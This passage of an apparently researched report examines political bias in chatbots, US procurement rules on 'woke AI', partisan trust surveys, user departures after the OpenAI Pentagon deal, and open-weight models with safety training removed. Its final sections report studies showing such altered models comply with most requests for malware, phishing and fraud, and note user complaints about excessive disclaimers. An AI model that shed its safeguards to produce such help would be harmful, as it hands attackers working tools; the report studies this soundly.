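The same clause bars a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Taken literally, this conflicts with truth-seeking, because a correct answer can disadvantage one viewpoint. A contractor worried about payment might therefore prefer a vague answer.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for use across the government, softened its AI contract clause after Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version mostly dropped that term, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that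 answers accurately and objectively. The executive order had made vendors pay to remove a model after a violation, but GSA capped this charge at 25% of the value of the affected order. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause starts on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow.

GSA also gave the government more discretion. Officials may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and they can now suspend a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor dealt with the problem.

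The Pentagon gave its buyers more discretion. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20, 2026 memo in which the department's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, said that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. He also supplied templates that each part of the department could adapt to the risk of a purchase. A company selling the same chatbot to all three agencies could therefore face a firm duty to test for bias, a duty to make reasonable efforts, and whatever terms a military buyer selects. The government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, reportedly because of a dispute over military use, not this order, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

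These contracts are also relevant to Paul Christiano's fear that irritation with cautious chatbots would turn people against safety work. GSA requires contractors to report within seven days any change that weakens safety guardrails or substantially increases bias. An administration hostile to "woke" AI still treats the loss of safeguards as a problem, at least in its purchasing.

### The fear of a tilt to the right

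Democrats fear that rules like these will push models to the right, and the wording of the order gives some support to that fear. Trump counted incorporating concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as a form of DEI, but a model summarizing research on hiring discrimination could hardly avoid them. All three of his examples also involve excesses associated with the left. A company that depends on federal contracts might decide that it is safer to err toward conservative-sounding answers, even if no official ever complains.

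The later documents are more even-handed. Vought left the words "such as DEI" out of his version of the neutrality principle, and the Energy Department's clause would forbid a lean towards either Republicans or Democrats. But officials still choose which answers to investigate. Democrats would have more reason to believe the rules apply equally to both sides if an agency penalized a right-leaning model.

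Public tests show no general move to the right since the order. In June 2026, three months after the agencies' deadline for updating their purchasing policies, every model in the Washington Post's test still leaned left. Grok favoured Republican candidates that autumn, but mostly when it could search the web. Because the studies used different models and methods, they could easily have missed a modest shift in either direction.

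OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias within months of the order. They may have been responding to it, but critics and academic researchers were also pressing them on bias. A vendor could satisfy a contract by adding hidden instructions to its government product without changing its public chatbot. The Energy Department's contractors give their test results to the government on request, so a change in the government product might never appear in public data. To detect such a change, researchers would have to put the same questions to versions of each model from before and after July 2025, including the editions that agencies use.

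### Vance's speech and the reply

Vice President JD Vance took the complaint further at Samford University in Birmingham, Alabama, on December 1, 2026 (Zimmermann, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, 2026). He said that the creators of almost every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive. Unless they answered to the American people, he said, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat" (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026).

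The order had covered only government purchases, but Vance wanted a law. He said that unless Congress protected free speech in the AI era, the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history, according to *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, Semblen's summary of the news coverage. The Republicans had just lost the midterms badly, and Vance was considering a run for president in 2028, according to PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026).

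The evidence supports part of what Vance said. American readers see a left-wing slant in most models, and Zhang and colleagues found the models more secular than many users. His explanation is weaker. If models simply took on their owners' politics, Grok should have been the exception, but readers in 2025 placed it furthest left. Similar training is a more likely cause of the slant.

Vance gave only one concrete example, saying that Claude "recently rewrote a homeowner's security system" so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen notes that news outlets repeated the claim without further detail. Without the homeowner's instructions and the code, nobody can tell whether Claude was following a rule, making a mistake or doing what someone had asked.

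Parker Molloy replied in The New Republic four days later. In *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) treated the charge as a political tactic and pointed out that Vance had made an exception for "the one guy who’s been caught doing it", meaning Musk. That exception is hard to defend, because Grok favoured Republicans in the midterm test, and anyone worried about owners' politics reaching voters should want to know why. But a politician can exploit a complaint that is also true, so Molloy's argument is a reason to doubt Vance's motives, not the ratings in which Democrats themselves saw a left-wing slant.

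### Democrats have become the less confident party

In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that Republicans had more confidence than Democrats in the companies that make chatbots. If left-leaning answers mainly alienated the right, Republicans should have had less. The researchers surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, counting independents who lean towards a party as supporters of it.

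| Share who are not confident in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | About the same as Republicans | 65% | About the same as Democrats | 53% |

The reported result is therefore correct on both questions. The 54% comes from subtracting the 20-point rise that Gottfried and colleagues report.

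The figures on regulation almost certainly reflect who was in power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans were the more sceptical party. By March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Democrats were more sceptical. In a separate Pew survey that month, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. The executive order on woke AI came four months later, so it can't have caused the reversal.

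The figures on companies matter more for the argument about backlash, because companies write the value policies. A 12-point gap opened over two years while independent tests kept finding that models leaned left. Other concerns must have worried Democrats more than any left-leaning answers reassured them, perhaps the closeness of some technology executives to Trump, or fears about jobs and the power of large companies.

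Republicans may still be troubled by bias. More than half of them lack confidence in the companies, and the share might be smaller if chatbots were neutral. "Responsibly" also covers more than bias. A Republican who finds ChatGPT preachy about gender could still think that OpenAI handles dangerous requests well, and a Democrat who likes its answers could distrust the company with personal data. But the pattern makes it hard to argue that perceived bias is the main influence on trust in AI companies. If bias does affect trust, other partisan concerns are large enough to hide the effect.

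Pew's questions to people who don't use chatbots can't settle the matter either. Gottfried and colleagues offered them five possible reasons for not using chatbots: lack of interest, privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how, and fear of being judged. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason. Political bias was not on the list, although some who suspected bias may have chosen inaccuracy.

### Do voters distrust the answers or believe the politicians?

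A Republican who distrusts chatbots may have read one-sided answers, or may have heard Trump and Vance call the products biased. Voters can also influence politicians. For example, the image-generation failures cited in Trump's order had angered users long before he signed it.

The blind ratings are the best evidence that the answers themselves contribute to perceived bias, especially since Democrats often saw a left-wing slant too, even though their own leaders had not warned them of one. But a reader who already believes that all chatbots are woke could still be influenced by that belief in a blind test, which may be one reason Republicans reported more slant.

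There is also good evidence that messages affect people's views even when the chatbots stay the same. A warning about ChatGPT's politics made it less persuasive, although the model had the same instructions, and the party with more confidence in regulation switched within months of a change of president. Vance's speech gave Republicans a reason to distrust most chatbots, and Molloy's reply gave readers on the left a reason to distrust Musk's chatbot, though neither changed any chatbot's answers.

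An experiment could separate the two causes by varying both. Researchers would randomly give people balanced or slanted answers, and randomly show half of each group a politician's warning first. Suppose they then measured trust on a scale from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers | 60 | 52 |
| Slanted answers | 55 | 43 |

Here slanted answers alone lower the score by 5 points, and the warning alone lowers it by 8. If the two effects added up, people who got both would score 47. They actually score 43, so the warning made the slant more damaging, perhaps because people who had been warned looked for it. DiGiuseppe and Robison varied only the warning, so they could not measure how much a real slant would have added to its effect.

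Outside the laboratory, a pollster who interviewed people every day around December 1 could check whether trust fell among Republicans after Vance's speech, when the models were the same as the day before. A pollster could also measure trust before and after a model update that changed the slant of answers but attracted no news coverage. If trust fell after speeches but stayed level after unreported updates, politicians would be the more likely cause. The best data would come from following the same people for a year and recording which chatbots they used, the answers they got, the political news they saw and how much they trusted the products.

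Surveys like Pew's, which record both party and chatbot use, allow a cheaper check. About half of American adults never use a chatbot, so they can't have learned to distrust one from its answers. If Republicans who don't use chatbots see as much bias as those who do, much of the belief must come from sources other than chatbots' answers. Researchers would have to exclude people who read AI summaries in search results, as six in ten adults do, and account for the possibility that people who expect bias avoid chatbots. They would also need to ask about bias directly, since confidence in a company covers far more than its chatbot's politics.

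## Whether users leave for other mainstream chatbots

Complaints about a chatbot's values affect safety mainly if some of the people who complain go elsewhere. The companies with the best records of departures publish few of them, so most of the evidence comes from analytics firms that estimate how many people download, open and delete each app. In the clearest case, many Americans deleted ChatGPT over a single weekend in early 2026. They were angry about a military contract rather than the chatbot's answers, and the rival that gained most had refused the military's terms.

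### What counts as switching

People may download an app out of curiosity and never open it again, and those who delete an app can still use the same account in a browser. Cancelled subscriptions would be better evidence that users left, but OpenAI publishes only totals. It had 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* (2026). A high App Store ranking, which made many of the headlines, is a poor measure of how much people use an app. Crawlora (2026) compared 40 AI apps in July and found that their ranking by web visits roughly matched their ranking by search interest, but not their App Store ranking.

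Many people also use several chatbots, so one can gain a user without another losing one. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated in the July edition of its monthly brief *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) that 86% of Americans who use chatbot apps used only one in the second quarter, 11% used two and 3% used more. It counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month, so someone who used ChatGPT daily and opened a more permissive chatbot twice a month for requests ChatGPT refuses would be counted as using only ChatGPT.

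Apptopia also compared how long people spent in their old app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a new one. Claude users who added ChatGPT, and Grok users who added either ChatGPT or Claude, spent more time in the old app afterward. Only ChatGPT users who added Claude spent less time in their old app, a drop of 13.5%.

Market shares depend heavily on the measure used. The table combines a survey from Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) with three sets of estimates. Apptopia's April brief estimates daily app users. ITHome's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) (roughly, "ChatGPT's global market share falls below 50% for the first time") reports monthly user estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives estimates of visits.

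| Measure (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it, February | 44% | 24% | 6% | 8% |
| Share of daily users of the top US chatbot apps, March | 38.7% | About 25% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Share of monthly users worldwide, May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Under 5% |
| Share of web and app sessions on six chatbots, September | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

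The session figures count every visit, so someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day adds ten sessions. Headlines about ChatGPT "losing half the market" and about its dominance can both be accurate.

### How a 295% jump can involve few people

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day. Sensor Tower published the figure in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which gives percentage changes but no counts.

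Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people have an app and 10,000 of them, or 0.1%, delete it on a normal day. A 295% rise brings the day's total to 39,500, which is only 0.4% of users. Lee reports that over the four days from February 28, average daily uninstalls were 200% above the previous month's level. In the example, that would be 30,000 deletions a day, or 80,000 more than normal over four days. The app would lose an additional 0.8% of its users, assuming nobody reinstalled it.

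Some news reports made the event look bigger than it was. Lee's 9% was the average change in uninstalls from one day to the next, but International Business Times' *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) contrasted the 295% with "average daily churn of 9 per cent", as if 9% of users normally left each day. At that rate, an app would lose 94% of its users in a month.

Comparisons with the previous year need a similar adjustment because ChatGPT had gained many users. According to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*, which also used Sensor Tower's data, ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Its monthly users had grown by 168% over the year to January and by 78% over the year to April. If all these figures cover the same population, uninstalls per user were two to three times as high in March as a year earlier, and about 30% higher in April.

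### The Pentagon contract

The uninstalls followed a dispute over military use of AI. According to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop limits on using them for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

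Hours later, OpenAI announced a contract to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman said the agreement contained the same core limits Anthropic had wanted, but many users thought the deal was opportunistic. He later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

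Lee reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in the App Store rose 775% on Saturday. ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and it reached first place in the US App Store for the first time.

The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but that was only 2% below the previous week's level, presumably because fewer people use it at weekends. On Monday, its daily users worldwide rose 3%. Claude's rose 10%, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so Claude's gain that day equalled about 0.17% of ChatGPT's audience.

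The organizers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). They counted people who shared a message or registered on the website as well as those who cancelled a subscription. Even if all 1.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business".

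This is good evidence that people will leave a chatbot over values, but it doesn't support the claim that strict value policies drive them out. ChatGPT's answers didn't change between Friday and Saturday, and the users who left were objecting to OpenAI's conduct. Those who chose Claude were moving to a company that had suffered for keeping its restrictions. Some also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. That suggests many of the boycotters were left-leaning, rather than the conservatives whom critics of "woke" chatbots have in mind.

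Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) gives ethical objections as reasons for leaving, alongside product complaints about wordiness, flattery and "the sense that every request gets a disclaimer". The complaint about disclaimers concerns the value policy. Finding out how many people left for that reason would require asking them, ideally before they had read the boycott's list of reasons.

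### How long it lasted

ChatGPT regained first place in the App Store on March 9, little more than a week after losing it. 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived, and TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026) concluded that news coverage had driven Claude's rise and that consumers' habits had not changed in a lasting way.

Claude's later growth contradicts the second conclusion. Its share of daily US app users rose from 1.3% in December to about 4% in February, 10% in March and 16.6% in July, according to Apptopia's September brief. The share fell to 14.4% in August, when downloads were 57% below their March peak. By October, Claude had 14.8% of American web visits to chatbots, close behind Gemini's 16.5%, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

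The boycott can explain only part of this growth, because Claude was already rising. It was 124th in the App Store in late January and entered the top ten on February 13, after Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's decision to show ads in ChatGPT. Its share of daily US users roughly tripled in February, mostly before the contract. In a March brief, Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to a better product and paid promotion, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny".

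That explanation seems right for the long rise but not for the weekend, because a better rival doesn't normally make people suddenly delete an app and leave one-star reviews. The contract most likely caused the burst of deletions and introduced many people to Claude, who then stayed if they found it useful.

ChatGPT's market share also began falling long before the boycott. Its share of daily US users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). By March, after the boycott, it was down to 38.7%. ChatGPT still grew worldwide, from 900 million weekly users in February to about 1.2 billion by November.

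Most of Claude's new users don't seem to have given up ChatGPT. In January, 58.3% of Claude's American app users also used ChatGPT, and by May 65.8% did, according to Apptopia's June brief. Claude's daily users grew twelvefold over the same period. If most of the newcomers had quit ChatGPT in protest, the share using both should have fallen. A sizeable minority could still have quit, since about a third of Claude's users didn't use ChatGPT in May, although some of them may never have used it.

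### Growth without a political cause

Gemini gained more from ChatGPT's decline than Claude did. Its share of daily US app users nearly doubled between August 2025 and February 2026, from about 13% to 25%. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, Gmail and Search, and the app rose quickly in the app charts in September 2025 after Google released a popular image generator. Either of these is a likelier cause of the growth than Gemini's neutrality, which American readers rated highest among the major chatbots in 2025.

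Surveys of users are consistent with this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked people why they had adopted their chatbots. ChatGPT users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important than better answers. Users gave Claude its highest ratings for technical tasks and Gemini its highest for creating content. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release that made opinion worse. One of the main complaints was that new weekly usage limits cut people off in the middle of a task. The app data doesn't show whether a user left over such a limit or over a refusal.

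Some people may also leave chatbots altogether. Daily use of the major US apps fell in June, July and August 2026, to 13.9% below its May peak, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was being merged into another app. Apptopia asked whether a public backlash against AI and its data centres was responsible, but found that the remaining users of most apps were spending more time in them. People who give up chatbots affect the safety argument very differently from people who move to a riskier one. In the break-even formula, the harm on the alternative system would be close to zero for those who give up chatbots, so their departure would make a strict policy look better.

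### Grok and Arya

If caution or a left-wing slant drives people away, chatbots marketed as the alternative should gain users. Grok is the most important test because Elon Musk promotes it as less restricted and less "woke" than its rivals.

For a year, Grok's growth seemed to support the critics. Its US market share rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026, according to Apptopia figures in The Financial Express' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026). Grok kept growing even while regulators criticized it over sexualized images of women and children. Apptopia's own briefs give a lower share, 15.3% in February, perhaps because they cover a different set of apps.

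Apptopia found that Grok then lost 28.2% of its daily American users between April and June 2026. The release of Grok 4.6 raised downloads by 16.6% in August but daily users by only 1.9%, and ChatGPT's users showed little interest in the new version. Musk had not made Grok noticeably more cautious or more left-wing in the meantime, so politics alone can't account for both Grok's earlier growth and its decline.

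Most of the users who left Grok were casual users. Those who stayed were increasingly heavy users, and growing shares of them also used ChatGPT and Claude. The overlap between Grok's and Claude's users grew by 171% from January to May, to 11.1%. Some Grok users were evidently willing to try a chatbot from Anthropic, a company Trump had called "Radical Left".

The data on who uses Grok are patchy. In Pew's February survey, 11% of men and 4% of women said they used it, according to *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026). Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* found that its use was rising among people with lower incomes and no degree, and falling among those who earned over $100,000. People associated Grok more with casual conversation than with practical jobs such as shopping or planning a week, so some may use it alongside ChatGPT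 rather than instead of it.

None of these figures break down Grok users by party. The best clue, though a weak one, is the earlier finding that Republicans on X favoured Grok for checking posts.

Gab's Arya would be a purer test because Gab markets it on its politics. Pew didn't ask about Arya, and Apptopia's market shares don't include it, though they do include DeepSeek, which had only 114,000 daily American users in March. Arya's audience is therefore probably very small. Its users may also have come from Gab's social network and never relied on ChatGPT.

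### Republicans still use ChatGPT

Pew's survey can be used to estimate roughly how many Republicans have stayed with ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. Republicans made up 45% of the sample, so about 22% of all adults were Republicans who used chatbots.

Among all adults, 49% used some chatbot and 44% used ChatGPT, so only about 5% used chatbots but not ChatGPT. Republican chatbot users made up 22% of adults. Even if everyone in that 5% were Republican, Republicans who used ChatGPT would still make up 17% of adults. At least three quarters of Republican chatbot users therefore used ChatGPT, which American readers and the Washington Post's test both found to lean left. The true share is probably higher, since some of the chatbot users who didn't use ChatGPT must be Democrats.

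By the same method, at most 18% of Republicans used Grok, and only if no Democrat did.

"Ever use" in these figures covers both people who rely on ChatGPT every day and people who tried it twice, and a Republican might use ChatGPT for recipes and Grok for politics. Gottfried and colleagues also finished interviewing on February 23, just before the Pentagon contract. But Republicans could hardly make up so much of ChatGPT's audience if perceived bias had driven large numbers of them away from mainstream chatbots.

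Other surveys show no broader Republican move away from AI. In May 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, according to Axios (2026). In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly, but Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that this gap disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation.

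### When a company changes a chatbot people already use

A sudden change in a chatbot's behaviour is a better test of whether users leave than slow shifts in market share, because the product changes while the users stay the same. OpenAI made such a change in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues describe how many users had become attached to GPT-4o's manner and found that GPT-5 responded to them differently. Altman quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October he promised a version that would act like a friend or use many emoji, but only for users who wanted that.

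OpenAI reversed the decision so fast that nobody can tell how many of these users would have left. People were already spending less time per day in ChatGPT before Gemini's rise that September, but this could have been caused by either the first withdrawal of GPT-4o or an April change that made the model less flattering. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Most people had adjusted to the newer models by then, whatever they felt about the first withdrawal. The remaining 0.1% still amounted to several hundred thousand people, and they may have been the most attached to GPT-4o.

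A change to Replika, an AI companion app, was much closer to a new value policy. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, stopped the companions from taking part in erotic role-play. Users described the change as losing a partner, and some said in forums that they were cancelling their subscriptions or trying rival apps. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Forum posts come from the most upset customers, so they can't show what share left, but Luka's retreat suggests that it considered the threat of losing customers serious. Replika's users had a stronger reason to leave than someone who gets an occasional refusal from ChatGPT, because Luka had removed what many of them were paying for.

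Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, went further in November 2025 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. These teenagers didn't choose to leave, so their departure isn't evidence of distrust. Where they went still matters, because a teenager who moved to an app with no age limit could be worse off. Pew found that 7% of adults under 30 used Character.AI three months later, but it didn't interview minors. Surveying the excluded teenagers would be one of the few ways to observe whether a stricter rule leads users to a less safe product.

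### Communities that left social media

Researchers have studied departures from social media more thoroughly. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both communities moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. The researchers counted posts, active users and newcomers before and after each move, and scored the posts for hostile language and other signs of radicalization.

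Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than on Reddit. But the users who followed r/The_Donald to its new site became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalization.

Whether such a move reduces harm depends on how much the forum shrinks and how much the share of abusive posts rises. For example, a hypothetical forum with 1,000 posts a day, 5% of them abusive, has 50 abusive posts a day. If it moves and shrinks to 400 posts a day, 10% of them abusive, the number of abusive posts falls to 40, even though the abusive share doubles. If 15% were abusive, the number would rise to 60.

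Ali and colleagues (2021) found a similar trade-off in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*. They matched accounts that Twitter and Reddit had suspended with the same people's accounts on Gab. These people posted more on Gab and became more toxic, but could reach a smaller audience.

Chatbots differ most from social networks in how much users lose by leaving. A social network is less useful when most of a user's friends and readers stay behind, which probably explains much of the shrinkage in audience. A chatbot, including an uncensored model on someone's own computer, works equally well however few people use it, so a chatbot user loses less by moving. A smaller audience also does less to limit the harm from a chatbot, because a person who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one answer.

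In other respects chatbots may carry less risk. Reddit acted against whole communities, whose members could move together and encourage one another, while most chatbot users decide alone whether to leave. The social media studies also dealt with people whose posts had broken the rules, so they provide little evidence about an ordinary customer who is tired of disclaimers and can get a different tone from Gemini or Claude without joining an extreme community.

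## Who uses models with their safety training removed

Someone who finds every mainstream chatbot too strict can download an open-weight model with much of its safety training removed. Removing it takes skill, but more than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, offer these modified models for anyone to download. If strict value policies drive people to dangerous systems, many users of these models should be former customers of ChatGPT or its rivals who got tired of refusals. Researchers have counted the models in detail, but they know much less about who uses them.

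### How often uncensored models comply

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored", "no-filter" and "roleplay". Excluding image generators and other unsuitable types left 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, as of September 2025. Because the search relied on what people wrote about their models, the count includes some storytelling models that may have kept their safeguards and misses altered models whose descriptions don't reveal the change.

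Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. Sokhansanj chose the 20 from different model families and sizes, favoring large and recent models, and used GPT-5 to classify whether each reply complied at least partly. These classifications matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300 replies. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One unaltered model complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%.

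The 80% measures danger imperfectly, because some of the requests were unsafe only by Chinese regulatory standards. One was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another was for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Most people outside China would want a chatbot to help with both. More worryingly, compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, rose from almost nothing in the unaltered models to more than 75% in the altered ones. But Sokhansanj didn't check whether the instructions would work, so a model that gave a useless recipe for a drug still counted as compliant.

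Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found a similar gap between 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. They sent the models five requests on each of 11 subjects that AI companies' usage policies restrict, and counted the replies without a refusal phrase.

| Subject of the request | Uncensored models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% |
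| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% |
| Tailored financial advice | 53% | 23% |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% |
| All 11 subjects | 69% | 23% |

Removing safety training weakens both the contested restrictions and the essential ones, so someone who only wants a model to write a campaign leaflet gets one that will usually help with malware too.

### Many models, few downloads

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public. Some of that growth probably came from people switching from other techniques, since models altered this way now outnumber the rest.

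Many of the listed models are also copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that others had made to run on ordinary computers. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after making them became much easier in late 2025, so the rise doesn't show that more people wanted them. Most producers (61%) published only one model.

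Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the repositories in the study combined, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads across the whole site between June 2020 and August 2025. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads are about 2% of that total. The true share may well be lower, because Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day per model, while Sokhansanj's total includes repeat downloads. But Sokhansanj had no download figures for about 10% of the repositories, which could make the true share higher.

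The number of model repositories on Hugging Face is a very poor measure of use, because a small share of models receives much of the traffic. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site, received 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models, but this seems to be a misreading, since the 2,875 were all the models that had made the top 200 in at least one week. About half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each. Downloads of uncensored models are also concentrated, with 20 accounts supplying 85.8% of them.

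Some larger download figures include models that nobody altered. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models. One of them, with almost 20 million downloads, is an original release from the French company Mistral and had no safeguards to remove. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases of this kind, and they account for about 40% of the total downloads implied by the researchers' average per model.

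### Why downloads don't count people

One person can account for many downloads. A hobbyist who tries ten models adds at least ten to the total, and someone who rents a new cloud computer each week may download the same model every time. Automated software can also download a model repeatedly without anyone using it. If people who downloaded uncensored models did so 20 times on average, 43.1 million downloads would represent about 2.2 million people. If the average were 200, they would represent about 215,000. Both averages are invented, and nobody has published a real one.

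Downloads can also understate the number of users. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users that ran on two uncensored models. The service needed to download each model only once to serve all of them. They found 52 such web services, most of which also offered ordinary models.

Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, equal to about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly audience in late 2026. Most of them presumably use ordinary models, but people can also download many models without an account. In the starting case of the break-even test, losing 1% of users would cancel the benefit of a strict policy only if those users were about eleven times as risky as average.

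### Role-play and sexual content

Sex and role-play are the most common specific purposes that the models' makers advertise. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of the 11,598 models they studied for stated purposes, and a model could have more than one.

| Advertised purpose | Share of models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 44% |
| Sexual or otherwise explicit role-play | 30% |
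| Sexual content | 21% |
| Sexual or otherwise explicit storytelling | 20% |
| Unrestricted coding | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 2% |

These labels show what the makers expected people to want. The makers seem to have been largely right, since 37 of the 52 web services offered explicit role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

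There is better data on how people use open models in general. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many companies. Role-play made up about 52% of the text that open models processed there, and programming another 15–20%. The study suggests that looser content filters make open models attractive for role-play, but it didn't include a user survey. Role-play also includes games and innocent storytelling, and its share of text may overstate its share of users if the conversations run long. Longpre and colleagues also warn that OpenRouter's users and models are not typical.

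These figures are better evidence about people who want fewer restrictions than about people who want none. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Nearly all the role-play must have taken place on other models, and closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's still handled about 42% of it. Their share had been about 70% in May 2025, so open models were gaining quickly. Frustration with filters may explain some of that shift, but the traffic data don't show how much was due to filters rather than to price or better open models.

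### Privacy, cost and convenience

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of motives. It analyses discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. It counts 284 remarks about building and experimenting, 144 about cost, 129 about privacy, 42 about role-play and 34 about censorship.

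Members who objected to censorship called commercial filters "paternalistic", and one compared a limited model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted uncensored models for purposes such as horror stories and erotic role-play. One woman said she preferred the role-play to pornography, which she found too focused on men and lacking in emotion. Others argued that a model reasons better without restrictions. None of the themes was a complaint that chatbots lean left.

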